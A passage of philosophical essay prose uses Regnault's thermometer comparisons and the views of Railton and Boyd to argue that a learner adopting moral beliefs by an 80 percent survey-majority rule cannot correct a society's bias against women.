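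In the 1840s, for example, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault wanted to know which kind of thermometer to trust, but he had no independent way to measure temperature. He compared thermometers of the same kind with one another. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different types of glass disagreed, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities. He could therefore tell that some mercury readings were wrong without knowing the true temperature.

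Agreement alone didn't prove the air thermometers right, since they might all have been wrong together. Physicists later developed a theory of heat that explained why gases behave so regularly and made many other testable predictions. Moral beliefs have no obvious equivalent, but Railton suggested one in 1986. He argued that when a society neglects a group's interests, it tends to produce discontent, which can push its norms towards taking everyone's interests into account. In the invented country, protests by women would be evidence that something was wrong.

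That is a source of information that the 80 percent rule ignores. But a government can suppress protest, and people also protest when they lose privileges they should never have had. To tell justified protests from these, a learner needs some premise such as that everyone's interests count equally. Railton builds this premise into his account of moral rightness, but a respondent who thinks men come first would reject it.

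Boyd's comparison also depends on where inquiry starts. He held that scientific methods became reliable only once the theories behind them were approximately true, and moral inquiry would likewise need a starting point that was roughly right. People who already care about suffering and fairness but have a blind spot about women plausibly have such a starting point. They have enough sound beliefs to work with, as Vavova requires, and could find the blind spot by comparing their treatment of women with their other commitments. The method wouldn't correct someone who started with much worse beliefs, such as the man who believed in random killing.

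A learner can't solve this problem by surveying a wider range of opinion. Suppose it runs the same survey in a neighbouring country, where 95 percent call a patient's sex irrelevant. It would discover that the two countries disagree, but if it pooled equal numbers of answers from each, only 52.5 percent would call sex irrelevant, and under the 80 percent rule it would still leave the bias uncorrected. To do better, the learner would have to decide which country to trust on this question.
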